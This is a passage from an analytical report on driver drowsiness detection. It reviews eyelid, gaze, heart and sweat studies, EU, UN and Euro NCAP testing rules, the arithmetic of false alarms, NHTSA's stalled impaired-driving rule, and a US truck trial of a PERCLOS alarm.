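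The result for the 41 adults could mean that losing two to four hours of sleep has little effect on the eyelids. But the researchers compared separate groups, so ordinary differences between people could have hidden a small effect. Another study, in which 16 young adults drove a simulator through the night, points towards the first explanation. PERCLOS had little relation to weaving while they were mildly or moderately tired, and mild sleepiness is what a driver is likely to feel first.

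### A commercial camera on a test track

The most informative recent test of a commercial camera comes from a sleep laboratory at Monash University in Melbourne. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, Cai, Manousakis and colleagues (2021) tested 16 people aged 21 to 33 and 17 aged 50 to 65. Each person drove a Honda Jazz around a closed track for two hours, once after a normal night's sleep and once after 29 hours awake. A camera from the Australian firm Seeing Machines, which employs some of the researchers, recorded the drivers' eyes. A driving instructor, who did not know whether the driver had slept, braked if a collision seemed likely, and the researchers counted each intervention as a near-crash.

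| | Younger, rested | Younger, 29 hours awake | Older, rested | Older, 29 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average KSS | 3.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Lane departures per 15 minutes | 0.22 | 2.47 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| PERCLOS | 3.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Eye closures over 0.5 seconds, per 15 minutes | 4.4 | 14.6 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Drivers with a near-crash | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 0 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

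In the younger group, sleep loss raised every measure in the table. The instructor ended nine of the group's 16 sleep-deprived drives early because the driver could no longer control the car safely. Yet the group's average PERCLOS was only 5.5%, less than half the 12% that the AAA Foundation used to classify a driver as drowsy. PERCLOS must have been much higher in some minutes than in others, so a system that averaged it over a long period could have failed to warn the driver during a dangerous drive.

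Without sleep, the older drivers also left their lane about three and a half times as often as when rested, but their PERCLOS barely rose. Cai and colleagues conclude that these drivers may not have been falling asleep, and suggest that sleep loss made them easier to distract. If so, a camera that detects only eye closure would miss much of the danger in this age group.

A simpler explanation is that the older drivers may have been less affected overall, with changes in their eyelids too small for a study of this size to confirm. Their lane departures and long eye closures rose by about a fifth as much as the younger group's, and their PERCLOS rose by about a seventh as much. Drooping lids, which become more common with age, also make the eye opening harder to measure. For this reason, the researchers checked their blink definition against the video, and for five of the older drivers they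 used only the right eye because the camera tracked the left one badly.

The camera produced no usable eye data for another three of the 33 people. Either the driver sat outside its field of view or the camera locked onto glare from the driver's glasses. The researchers had set up the car themselves, with the camera directly in front of the driver.

### Lapses with the eyes open

A driver can also fail to respond while looking straight at the road. Abe warns that PERCLOS alone may miss inattention or distraction caused by sleepiness, because it measures only eyelid closure. This could be why steering data sometimes predict a drowsy driver's lane departures better than eyelid data do.

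One possible remedy is to measure where the driver looks. Gaze entropy measures how widely and unpredictably a person looks around the scene, and a camera system can calculate it while the eyes are open. *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* reports a track study in which people drove for two hours after a night without sleep, and changes in the spread of their gaze could predict when the car would leave its lane. The method needs a camera that tracks gaze accurately. It would also have to account for traffic, junctions and advertising, which change where an alert driver looks.

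### Night-shift workers and their own judgement

Most drivers never get as sleepy at the wheel as volunteers kept awake for 29 hours. *Feeling sleepy?* (Anderson, Cai and colleagues, 2023) studied a more common situation, driving after a night shift. Sixteen night-shift workers aged 19 to 65 drove a minivan around a closed track for two hours, once after a night's sleep and once after a night at work, when they had slept for 24 minutes on average. They wore Optalert glasses and brain-wave electrodes, and rated their own sleepiness every 15 minutes.

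A safety observer had to brake in six of the 16 drives after a night shift and in none of the drives after sleep. Scores on the Johns Drowsiness Scale reached 4.5, which the researchers classed as severe, about 4.6 times an hour after a night shift and 0.8 times an hour after sleep. An alarm set at that level would have sounded nearly once an hour for rested drivers, none of whom needed an emergency stop. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the electrodes recorded five microsleeps in the rested drives.

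These appear to be the same drives as in the track study of night-shift workers in Abe's list, in which the time spent with closed eyes did not change. The Johns scale, which uses eyelid speed as well as eye closure, did rise.

The drivers' own ratings worked better than their reputation suggests. The researchers tested how well each rating predicted an emergency stop in the following 15 minutes, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The sleepiness ratings scored above 0.81, and noticeable symptoms preceded every emergency stop. The ratings were much worse at predicting lane departures, where the successful ones scored between 0.59 and 0.65. The head dropping forward, a symptom many camera systems look for, did not predict emergency stops.

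The method probably makes self-rating look more accurate than it is, because someone prompted every 15 minutes pays more attention to being tired than someone driving home alone. Also, only six of the drivers needed an emergency stop. Still, the result is evidence against the common belief that people fall asleep at the wheel without warning.

Optalert takes the opposite view. Its chief marketing officer, Zubrinich, writes in *How should automakers address consumer acceptance of driver monitoring systems* that the KSS was wrong 12% of the time in predicting lane departures and the Johns scale 4%. He does not name the study, but he describes people who stayed awake for 32 to 34 hours before a two-hour drive on a closed track, which matches a study of 12 drivers by Soleimanloo, Wilkinson and colleagues (2019), *Eye-blink parameters detect on-road track-driving impairment following severe sleep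 deprivation*. Soleimanloo and colleagues conclude that eyelid measures can monitor and predict drowsy lane departures, which supports the company's general approach.

The 12% and 4% figures are hard to interpret by themselves. If drivers left their lane in 12% of the scored periods, a scale that never identified anyone as sleepy would also be wrong 12% of the time. Zubrinich does not separate missed departures from false alarms. With only 12 drivers, one unusual person could also change the result considerably. His claim that people in nearly all drowsy crashes mistakenly thought they were fit to drive is hard to reconcile with what Anderson and colleagues found.

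### Rested drivers on real roads

Researchers at Virginia Tech studied drowsiness without depriving drivers of sleep. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026) analyses data from 61 normally rested people who drove an instrumented car on the road in conditions dull enough to make them drowsy. The researchers reasoned that these drivers' change from alertness to drowsiness would be more typical of ordinary motorists.

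Their results are less favourable to self-rating. The drivers' KSS scores identified 64% to 74% of drowsy cases, depending on which reference the researchers used, and wrongly flagged 22% to 32% of alert ones. PERCLOS, other eye-closure measures and ratings by observers found more of the drowsy cases. The drivers tended to rate themselves as sleepier than a researcher in the car rated them.

The drivers may have been right in those cases. On the Swedish motorway described earlier, observers missed most of the moments when drivers' sleepiness rose, so some of these false alarms may have been early signs that observers could not see. Eye closures of more than two seconds are better evidence of drowsiness, since they occurred almost entirely when both driver and researcher gave high ratings. However, by the time they occur, the driver is already in danger.

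### Detectors that use the heart, sweat and breathing

The best-known heart-based detector comes from Japan. In *Heart Rate Variability-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection and Its Validation With EEG*, Fujiwara and colleagues (2019) recorded the heartbeats of 34 people in a driving simulator. Their program learned normal heartbeat variation and gave an alarm when several measures departed from it together. A sleep specialist used brain waves to mark when people fell asleep. The program gave an alarm before 12 of 13 sleep onsets, with 1.7 false alarms an hour.

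Unlike most studies of body signals, this one counts events and false alarms in a way a driver would recognise. But with only 13 sleep onsets, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. A driver who stayed awake through a four-hour journey could expect about seven false alarms.

On real roads, heart rate variability has been much less accurate. Persson and colleagues pooled three Swedish road studies, used 24 heart measures and took drivers' KSS ratings as the truth. Their model was 64% accurate at sorting drivers into three levels of sleepiness. Accuracy dropped to 44% on drivers whose data it had not been trained on, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common levels.

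Some simulator studies report far higher figures, but with easier tests. In *Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Amidei, Spinsante and colleagues (2023) measured skin conductance with a wristband while nine people drove a simulated motorway at night for 40 minutes. Their best model distinguished three levels of sleepiness with 89.4% accuracy. The participants rated their own sleepiness only every ten minutes, and the researchers applied each rating to all 40 of the 15-second segments it covered, so the 1,440 segments were labelled from only 36 ratings. The researchers used ordinary tenfold cross-validation, which puts segments from the same drive in both the training and test sets. The model could therefore do well by recognising a person's usual skin conductance in a particular ten minutes.

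The wristband took four readings a second, and the researchers improved their score by adding points along straight lines between the readings until there were 256 a second. The added points contain no new information about the driver's sweat, so the improvement came from how the software processed the signal. A better sensor may also help. In a side test with two people, accuracy was about 92% with electrodes on the fingers and 83% with the wristband, but few people would drive wearing finger electrodes.

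### One signal or several

The fairest way to test whether a second sensor helps is to record both signals from the same people. Awais, Badruddin and Drieberg (2017), in *A Hybrid Approach to Detect Driver Drowsiness Utilizing Physiological Signals*, recorded heart activity (ECG) and brain waves (EEG) from 22 students who drove a simulated highway for 80 minutes. They used video to identify when the students became drowsy. In another simulator study, *Multi-Level Classification of Driver Drowsiness*, Ebrahimian, Nahvi and colleagues (2022) recorded 30 men with an ECG and a thermal camera, which detects breathing from the changing temperature around the nostrils. Three observers rated the men's drowsiness.

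| | Awais and colleagues | Ebrahimian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 11 | 30 |
| Levels of drowsiness | 2 | 3 |
| Heart signal alone | 70% | 78% |
| Other signal alone | 76% (brain waves) | 81% (breathing) |
| Both signals | 81% | 91% |
| Tested on unseen people | Yes | No |

In both studies, combining the two signals was more accurate than using either alone, but the gain in the first study was small. Awais and colleagues classified 110 minutes of driving, half alert and half drowsy. They classified 84 minutes correctly using brain waves alone and 89 after adding the heart signal. Neighbouring minutes from one person are much alike, so one or two drivers could account for the whole difference.

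Only 11 of the 22 students became drowsy, and the researchers excluded the rest, so they never tested the detector on anyone who stayed alert for the whole drive, as drivers usually do. The combined detector misclassified 9 of the 55 alert minutes they tested. The researchers had also used data from all 11 remaining students to choose which measurements to include, so the test drivers were not completely new to the system.

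Ebrahimian and colleagues' 91% accuracy in distinguishing three levels of drowsiness is even less certain. They cut the recordings into two-minute windows, each sharing 72 seconds with the next, and divided these at random between training and testing, so almost every test window would have overlapped with a training window from the same drive. They conclude that their method is better than Persson and colleagues', which reached 64%, but the recording conditions also differed greatly. When they tried to distinguish five levels, accuracy fell to 67%. Most errors were between neighbouring levels, such as fully awake and slightly drowsy.

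Virginia Tech's road data, which come from more people in more realistic conditions, also support combining measures. However, brain waves are a poor choice for the second signal. Awais and colleagues reached 81% with only two electrodes, one on the scalp and one on the neck, but drivers are unlikely to wear even those every day.

### Why simulators and roads give different answers

Drivers in a simulator have little reason to fight sleep, because falling asleep has no consequences, and the scenery is usually dull by design. Half of the students in Awais and colleagues' experiment became visibly drowsy within 80 minutes, although the researchers had not deprived them of sleep. On a road, fear of a crash, other traffic and the movement of the car help to keep a tired person alert.

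According to Abe, drivers in a simulator had their eyes closed for more of the time when the car controlled its own speed and steering than when they drove it themselves, even during the day. The difference disappeared on a real motorway in daylight. Abe suggests that real risk prevents some of the drowsiness that comes from having too little to do.

Simulators and test tracks also produce different data. A simulator drive can continue while the driver sleeps for several seconds, and such episodes are easy to detect. On a track, an instructor intervenes before that happens. In Cai and colleagues' study, 12 of the 33 sleep-deprived drives ended before the full two hours, so the researchers have no recordings of the sleepiest people for the remaining time. Track tests of a detector therefore include fewer extreme cases and more borderline ones.

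Simulator rooms also remove many causes of error. Amidei and colleagues kept theirs at 23°C, which matters for a sensor that measures sweat, and Ebrahimian and colleagues worked in a dark, controlled room. A car on the road lacks these controls, which probably explains part of the gap between the results from heart measurements in simulators and those on Swedish roads. The stricter test on unseen drivers also explains part of the gap.

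A closed track is only a partial substitute for a public road. Cai and colleagues' track had traffic lights, a give-way junction and railway signs, but no other traffic or pedestrians. An instructor sat beside the driver, a technician sat behind, and the car stopped every half hour for a questionnaire. Asking people about their sleepiness can make them more alert for up to two minutes. These interruptions should make drowsiness rarer than when driving home alone, while the lack of traffic should make it more common. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

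### How early the signs appear

A drowsiness detector needs to warn drivers early enough for them to find somewhere to stop, because an alarm wakes a sleepy person only briefly. A detector that recognises drowsiness only once the car has left its lane is of little use. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 27 kilometres in 15 minutes, which on many motorways is enough to reach a rest area, but less than two kilometres in one minute.

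The eye measures in Cai and colleagues' study did not reliably provide that much time. Among the younger drivers, near-crashes began after about 15 minutes of driving, but blink length and PERCLOS rose markedly only after about 30. Self-rated sleepiness began to climb between those two times. These are group averages, so the drivers who nearly crashed early may have shown signs of drowsiness that the averages hide. Even so, a system that waited for a clear rise in the eye measures over the drive would have warned some of them too late.

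Many accuracy figures do not measure early detection. Awais and colleagues compared the five minutes before a visible sign of drowsiness with the five minutes after it, and labelled the earlier period as alert. This trained their detector to give no warning in the minutes when one would have helped most. To measure lead time, researchers have to record when an alarm sounded and how long afterwards the person fell asleep or left the lane. Fujiwara and colleagues came closest to this by counting only alarms that sounded before sleep began.

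An early estimate can also be too imprecise to act on. Abe cites a study of 30 patients with known or suspected sleep disorders who tried to stay awake in a quiet room. PERCLOS indicated the start of sleep earlier than brain waves did, but the 95% interval around the estimate was 21.1 minutes.

Drowsiness checks may be most useful before the drive begins. In another study that Abe reviews, night-shift workers took a short test before driving for two weeks. Blink duration and PERCLOS during the test were the best predictors of whether their eyes would close for more than half a second on the drive. Asking drivers how sleepy they feel may also work. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of healthcare workers going home after very long shifts, in which 91% of the drives with a dangerous event followed a KSS rating above 6 at the start. That figure doesn't include how many people with the same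 rating got home safely, so it can't be used to work out how often such a check would stop someone who could have driven without trouble.

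## Approval tests, safety ratings and the arithmetic of false alarms

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, an approval authority has to certify that it meets the technical rules, which include a minimum standard for drowsiness warnings. The standard is low, since a system that warns five out of ten sleepy drivers can pass. The pass mark also does not depend on how many alert drivers the system warns.

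### The European drowsiness test

The approval test for what EU law calls driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341*. The regulation has applied since July 2022 to cars, vans, trucks and buses that can go faster than 70 km/h.

The regulation requires a DDAW system to monitor drowsiness indirectly, by analysing how the driver handles the vehicle, and the European Commission recommends using steering or lane position. A drowsy driver tends to make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car tends to wander more within its lane. Manufacturers may add other measurements, including physiological ones, so a camera can help but isn't needed to pass. The system must switch on above 70 km/h and start monitoring within five minutes. It has to work by day and night, but only on multi-lane roads with visible lane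 markings and in weather that doesn't limit it. A car can therefore meet the standard without offering drowsiness warnings in town or on an unmarked country road.

No machine can imitate a sleepy driver well enough to test such a system, so the manufacturer tests it on people and gives the results to the authority. At least ten people take part, none of whom helped to develop the system. They drive either a simulator or a real car with a safety backup, such as a second driver with duplicate pedals. Once they reach KSS 6, they rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The system must warn them at KSS 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may warn them at KSS 7. The Commission recommends muting the warning during the test, because the sound could wake the participant before the next rating.

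The table shows how the manufacturer scores some typical sequences of ratings.

| Ratings, five minutes apart | Did the system warn? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 | Yes | Hit |
| 7, 7 | No | Not counted |
| 7, 8, 8 | No | Miss |
| 7, 8, 7 | No | Not a miss, recorded as an outlier |
| 7, 8, 6 | No | Excluded as unreliable |
| 5, 5 | Yes | False alarm, with no effect on the pass mark |

This scoring favours the system. A warning counts as a hit if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or more, but the absence of a warning counts as a miss only if the driver reaches 8 and stays there. A driver who remains at 7 for an hour can therefore give the system a hit but not a miss. Ignoring a single rating of 8 is reasonable because people sometimes misjudge how sleepy they are, but the regulation has no similar check on hits.

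The manufacturer then calculates the system's sensitivity for each participant and averages the results. The average must exceed 40%, or 35% if the test took place on an open road. If each of ten people has one drowsy episode, the system passes if it warns at least five of them, or four on an open road.

A system can also pass if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. With the usual formula for an interval around an average, the lower end is about 23% if the system warns five of ten drivers. Testing more drivers narrows the interval, which makes this option easier to meet. A system that warned only 30 of 100 drivers would pass, because the lower end would be about 22%.

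The European Commission prefers this second option because it is supposed to ensure that the system works equally well for all drivers. But an interval around an average does not show how well the system works for each driver. In the example, 70 of the 100 drivers got no warning.

Manufacturers may replace the KSS with another reference measure, such as brain waves, PERCLOS or video ratings by at least three sleep experts, if they show that its threshold is equivalent to KSS 8. A camera system scored against PERCLOS is likely to agree with it partly because both measure the eyelids. Both would count a driver who stops responding but keeps their eyes open as alert.

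An independent testing organisation reviews the manufacturer's evidence and may ask for the raw data. It also runs at least one test on the vehicle, but the manufacturer proposes the procedure. The vehicle passes as soon as it gives a warning. If it fails, the organisation may repeat the test up to two times.

### What the pass mark leaves out

The regulation defines false positives and true negatives, but neither pass criterion uses them. The only protection for alert drivers is a general duty to design the system to "avoid or minimise the system error rate under real driving conditions", and the regulation sets no numerical limit for that rate.

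The choice of participants also hides false alarms. Every driver included in the results must have produced at least one hit or miss, and manufacturers may select such drivers from a larger test. If a driver stays alert for the whole drive and gets six false warnings, the manufacturer can leave that driver out.

A device with no sensors could reach the pass mark of 40% sensitivity. Suppose each driver's ratings go 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, so that any warning within those 20 minutes is a hit. A device that beeped at random, on average 1.6 times an hour, would catch about 41% of these drivers. It would also beep just as often at drivers who were wide awake. It should not get approval, because manufacturers must also explain what their system measures and how this relates to drowsy driving. But a sensitivity of 40% is not evidence that a system can recognise drowsiness unless its false alarm rate is also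 known.

There is a case for a low pass mark. The European Commission wanted a level realistic for technology it considered immature. Requiring much higher sensitivity, still with no limit on false alarms, would push manufacturers to make their systems warn more often. With the requirement at 40%, they can choose a setting that warns less often and annoys fewer customers. Annoyed drivers can turn the warnings off, but only until the car is next started.

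### UN Regulation 182

The EU test has since become the model for an international one. In March 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Regulation 182 on drowsiness warnings by 35 votes to none, according to *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The UN asked the drafting group to base the new regulation on the EU one, according to GlobalAutoRegs's *Driver Drowsiness and Distraction Warning Systems (DDADWS)*. In April 2025, Australian experts reported that the UN requirements should align with the EU's technical ones. The first version therefore mostly extends the European approach to more countries. The main difference is legal, because countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the process in each of them. The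 EU voted in favour, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) notes that the new UN regulations will be binding on the Union.

The drafting group is working on a second version, which may bring larger changes. It plans to submit that version for adoption in October 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG*. Australia presented a paper on possible improvements in October 2025. If the group wants a numerical limit on false alarms, it would probably have to wait for the second version.

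### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety star ratings, asks for more than the law does. Manufacturers don't have to meet its criteria, but a poor rating can hurt sales. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring. Distraction and phone use account for 15, and the other ten cover drivers who are impaired, asleep or unresponsive. Two of those ten are for detecting impairment by alcohol or drugs.

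Manufacturers must submit a dossier of evidence at least two months before testing. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) recommends how often a system should detect each state and how many false alerts it should give, but a system doesn't have to meet these values to pass. The October 2025 edition is still the current one on Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving* page, alongside the July 2026 protocol.

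| State | Definition | Points | Suggested detection rate | Suggested false alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | KSS above 7, or an equivalent | 2 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 | 40% | 0.005 |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | 2 | 60% | 0.001 |

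For someone who drives an hour a day, these rates mean a false drowsiness alert every two days, a false microsleep alert about every three months and a false sleep alert about every seven months. The car would wrongly classify the driver as unresponsive about once every three years. Systems that detect alcohol or drugs have the same 0.5 limit as drowsiness systems because the car responds the same way to either kind of detection.

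To earn points, a system has to work for drivers from about 16 to 80 years old, from small women to large men, with all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. It also has to work with eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, a range that includes the naturally narrow eyes that cause trouble for fixed thresholds. It must work in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in daylight, and cope with clear glasses, beards, face masks and talking.

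Euro NCAP is more lenient about other obstacles. If dark sunglasses, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up, a hat or a hand at the top of the wheel blocks the camera's view, the car only has to tell the driver within ten seconds that monitoring isn't working. Manufacturers don't have to show that the system works while the driver is eating, laughing, singing or rubbing their eyes, but they must describe how these actions affect it.

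These conditions are much broader than those in most public datasets, but the suggested evidence for them is limited. For measuring false alerts, Euro NCAP suggests at least one person in each band of height, age, skin tone and eye opening, and at least one man and one woman, so three well-chosen people could fill every category. The guidance gives no minimum number of participants who are supposed to be drowsy or asleep.

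Euro NCAP's laboratories check some of the manufacturer's claims on a test track. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has a test driver keep their head still and close their eyes for up to four seconds to imitate a microsleep, or up to seven to imitate sleep. The driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses, and the timing of the warning may be off by no more than about 0.2 seconds. Acting is less of a problem here than in the recorded datasets, because Euro NCAP defines these states by how long the eyes are closed. The test shows whether the camera can measure eye closure, but not whether it would recognise someone really falling asleep, whose head may drop or whose eyes may stay half open.

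Nobody can act out KSS 8 convincingly, so Euro NCAP judges drowsiness detection mainly from the dossier, although it can investigate further. It also sends a test driver onto public roads to note unnecessary warnings, including drowsiness alerts when the driver feels wide awake. Euro NCAP may withhold points if the problem is serious enough. Unlike the EU test, this gives manufacturers a reason to limit false alarms, but Euro NCAP sets no number of false alerts at which a car loses points.

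### Rates too low to verify

Euro NCAP suggests that manufacturers measure false alerts over 1,800 to 6,000 minutes of driving by day and the same at night, or 60 to 200 hours in total. This is enough to check the drowsiness figure, because if a system gives 20 or fewer false alerts in 60 hours, its true rate is below 0.5 an hour with 95% confidence.

A 200-hour test with no false alerts is too short to show that a system meets the suggested limits for microsleep, sleep and unresponsive-driver alerts. If a system gives false alerts at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so a test with no false alerts rules out only rates above about 3/T. After 60 hours without a false alert, the true rate could still be as high as 0.05 an hour. After 200 hours, it could still be 0.015 an hour, which is 1.5 times the limit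 for microsleep, three times the limit for sleep and 15 times the limit for an unresponsive driver.

| State | Suggested limit per hour | Hours needed without a single false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Microsleep | 0.01 | 300 |
| Sleep | 0.005 | 600 |
| Unresponsive driver | 0.001 | 3,000 |

If there are any false alerts, the test has to be longer still. Even 3,000 hours is feasible for a large manufacturer, since 50 cars driven two hours a day would cover that in a month. Engineers can also run new software on old recordings instead of repeating the drives.

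The formula assumes that false alerts are equally likely in every hour, whoever is driving, but they probably cluster in certain drivers, such as those with narrow eyes or reflective glasses. If one driver in ten is prone to false alerts, a test with three drivers has a 73% chance of including none of them, however many hours each one drives. Adding drivers would therefore often improve the test more than adding hours.

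Manufacturers also have to decide which alerts were false. Under Euro NCAP's guidance, they record ordinary driving and review every detection afterwards. Reviewers can confirm a three-second eye closure fairly easily, but they often miss the early stages of drowsiness, so some of the alerts they count as false may have been correct.

### How many warnings are right

Even if a system met the suggested values for drowsiness, most of its warnings would be false. Suppose drivers have 20 drowsy episodes in 1,000 hours of driving. This number is an assumption, but it matches the 2% of driving time in the report's first example if each episode lasts an hour. A system with 40% sensitivity would detect eight episodes and miss 12. At 0.5 false alerts an hour, it would also give 500 false alerts, so 8 of its 508 warnings (1.6%) would be correct. With the same sensitivity but only 0.01 false alerts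 an hour, the rate suggested for microsleep, it would give ten false alerts, and 8 of its 18 warnings (44%) would be correct.

The results depend heavily on who is driving. The table keeps the 40% sensitivity and changes the number of drowsy episodes.

| Drowsy episodes in 1,000 hours | Correct warnings | Share correct at 0.5 false alerts an hour | Share correct at 0.01 false alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
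| 20 | 8 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 100 | 40 | 7.4% | 80% |
| 200 | 80 | 14% | 89% |

If a system gives 0.5 false alerts an hour, drivers would need to have at least 1.25 drowsy episodes an hour for half its warnings to be right, which is implausible even on a night shift. If drivers have 20 episodes in 1,000 hours, the system could give no more than one false alert every 125 hours (0.008 an hour) for at least half its warnings to be right.

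In the first example, 27% of the detector's warnings were correct, even though it gave 2.9 false alerts an hour, nearly six times the rate suggested here. It looked better because the example counted each drowsy minute separately. Counting by episode is closer to what a driver needs, since one warning should be enough to make them look for a place to stop.

A system whose alerts are correct only 1.6% of the time can still be worth having. It gives 62.5 false alerts for every correct one, so it does more good than harm if the benefit of a correct alert outweighs the annoyance of the false ones. An alert that prevents a fatal crash easily meets that test. But this argument assumes that the driver still pays attention after dozens of false alerts. If drivers learn to ignore the alerts or turn them off, the correct ones lose their value.

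### Choosing a threshold

A lower warning threshold catches more drowsy drivers but also warns more alert ones. Suppose a system's drowsiness score runs from 0 to 100. In an hour of alert driving, the highest score averages 30 with a standard deviation of 10. In a drowsy episode, it averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If both follow a normal distribution, the system would give these results over 1,000 hours with 20 drowsy episodes:

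| Threshold | Episodes detected | False alerts | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 159 | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 23 | 30% |
| 60 | 5 | 1.4 | 79% |

No threshold in the table both detects most episodes and gives mostly correct warnings. At 40, the system detects three-quarters of the episodes, but nearly all its warnings are false. At 60, most of its warnings are correct, but it misses three-quarters of the episodes. The first two settings would pass the EU test and the third would fail, although alert drivers would find the third least annoying.

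Engineers have to make the scores of alert and drowsy drivers overlap less to reduce both kinds of error. For example, if a personal baseline halved the spread of the alert scores, a threshold of 45 would produce the same 1.4 false alerts as a threshold of 60 does in the table, but would detect about 13 episodes instead of five.

Euro NCAP lets manufacturers consider earlier signs of drowsiness when deciding whether a short eye closure is a microsleep. A closure of 1.5 seconds is more likely to be sleep after an hour of slowing blinks than in the first few minutes of a morning commute, when the driver may be rubbing an eye.

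Drivers can't choose the threshold, because Euro NCAP gives no points to systems with adjustable sensitivity. This prevents people from turning the sensitivity down until the system is useless, but a driver whose face often causes false alarms can only tolerate them or switch the system off.

### When the car does more than warn

How many errors are acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. A false chime briefly distracts an alert driver. Euro NCAP gives only half a point for a drowsiness warning and the other 1.5 points for making the car's safety systems more sensitive. Forward-collision warnings or automatic braking must start at least 0.2 seconds earlier, which is about six metres at 110 km/h, and the car must help the driver stay in the lane. Increasing the sensitivity by mistake also does little harm, since an alert driver may not notice the change unless another car gets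 close. The driver cannot cancel the extra sensitivity, but the system may end it if it detects that the driver is alert.

Stopping the car is more serious. For an unresponsive driver, Euro NCAP awards points only if the car can slow to a safe stop, or at least to below 10 km/h, while keeping its lane and its distance from traffic ahead. Suppose a driver becomes unresponsive once in 100,000 hours (again an invented figure). In a million hours, a system that met Euro NCAP's suggested values would detect six of the ten cases and wrongly classify a driver as unresponsive 1,000 times, so only 0.6% of its detections would be correct.

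This would be unacceptable if every detection stopped the car, but the car first gives a distinct warning and must begin to take over within five seconds. Only a conscious driver can respond and cancel the stop, so the response works as a second test that filters out most false detections before they can do much harm.

### The American plan to stop drunk drivers

A system that stops people from driving because they may be drunk cannot rely on the same test, since a drunk driver can also respond to a warning. In 2021, the US Congress ordered a rule that would require such technology in new passenger vehicles. The technology must work without the driver doing anything, and prevent or limit driving if it detects impairment. It may measure alcohol, infer impairment from how the person drives, or do both.

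The rule was due by November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. In February 2026, the road safety agency NHTSA told Congress that it had still not issued the rule because no product on the market could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and error rates around the legal limit were still unacceptably high (*Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, 2026). These findings concern alcohol, not drowsiness. NHTSA notes that most camera systems in cars aim to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, but it does not assess how well they do so.

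The agency's main argument is about scale. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA writes that even 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors. That estimate seems too low. If the system makes one decision per trip and gets 0.1% wrong, it makes about 227 million errors a year.

The problem is again that most drivers are not impaired. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. If each episode is one trip, and the system is 99.9% accurate for both drunk and sober drivers, it would stop nearly all of the 127 million drunk trips but also about 227 million sober ones. Only 36% of the drivers it stops would be drunk. For that share to reach 99%, the system could wrongly stop no more than about six in every million sober trips.

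Missed cases also do harm. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. NHTSA expects the technology to save many lives once it is mature. But a false alarm that keeps a car from starting might strand a sober person at night or prevent them from getting to a hospital, and the rule would apply even to people who never drink. NHTSA has not decided how accurate a system must be.

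NHTSA considers it likely to be effective to stop a drunk driver before the car moves, whereas stopping a moving car in its lane could cause new dangers. Preventing the car from starting is less useful against drowsiness, which often develops during the drive.

The American rule also needs a different kind of test, because US law requires a safety standard to have an objective procedure that lets a manufacturer know for certain in advance whether its vehicle will pass. For alcohol, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. A camera system that infers impairment from the face would need new test tools, which the agency has not yet developed. The EU avoided this difficulty for drowsiness by letting manufacturers test their systems on real people, whose results vary from one group to the next. NHTSA gave Congress no date for proposing its rule.

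## What happened in trucks and cars in everyday use

Finding out whether people act on a drowsiness warning takes months of ordinary driving. Most of the evidence comes from trucks, because a haulage company can fit the same device to many vehicles and run it silently before turning on the alarm.

### The American truck trial

In the 2000s, NHTSA and the US agency for truck safety tested a PERCLOS alarm with working truckers. Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues analysed the results in *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (2009). The 102 drivers worked for three haulage companies and covered 2.4 million miles (3.9 million kilometres) in 46 trucks. The 78 drivers in the test group drove with the device silent for at least two weeks, then with the alarm on for about nine. The other 24 never heard the alarm. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that drivers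 were not assigned to groups purely at random.

The device was a near-infrared camera on the dashboard. It gave a single tone when PERCLOS reached 8% to 10%, depending on the setting. At 12% it sounded a repeating alarm that the driver had to silence with a button. It worked only in dim light and at higher speeds, and it could not detect the eyes of drivers who wore glasses.

Almost all the device's alerts were wrong. The researchers looked only at steady driving in the dark, where the device should have performed best, and counted 74,638 alerts, or about 1.6 for every hour in the whole dataset, including daytime. Reviewers watched the video for 15,386 of these alerts and attributed only 721 (4.7%) to slow eye closure. For the typical driver, the share was 1.3%, and 31 of the 90 drivers who triggered alerts had no valid ones in the sample.

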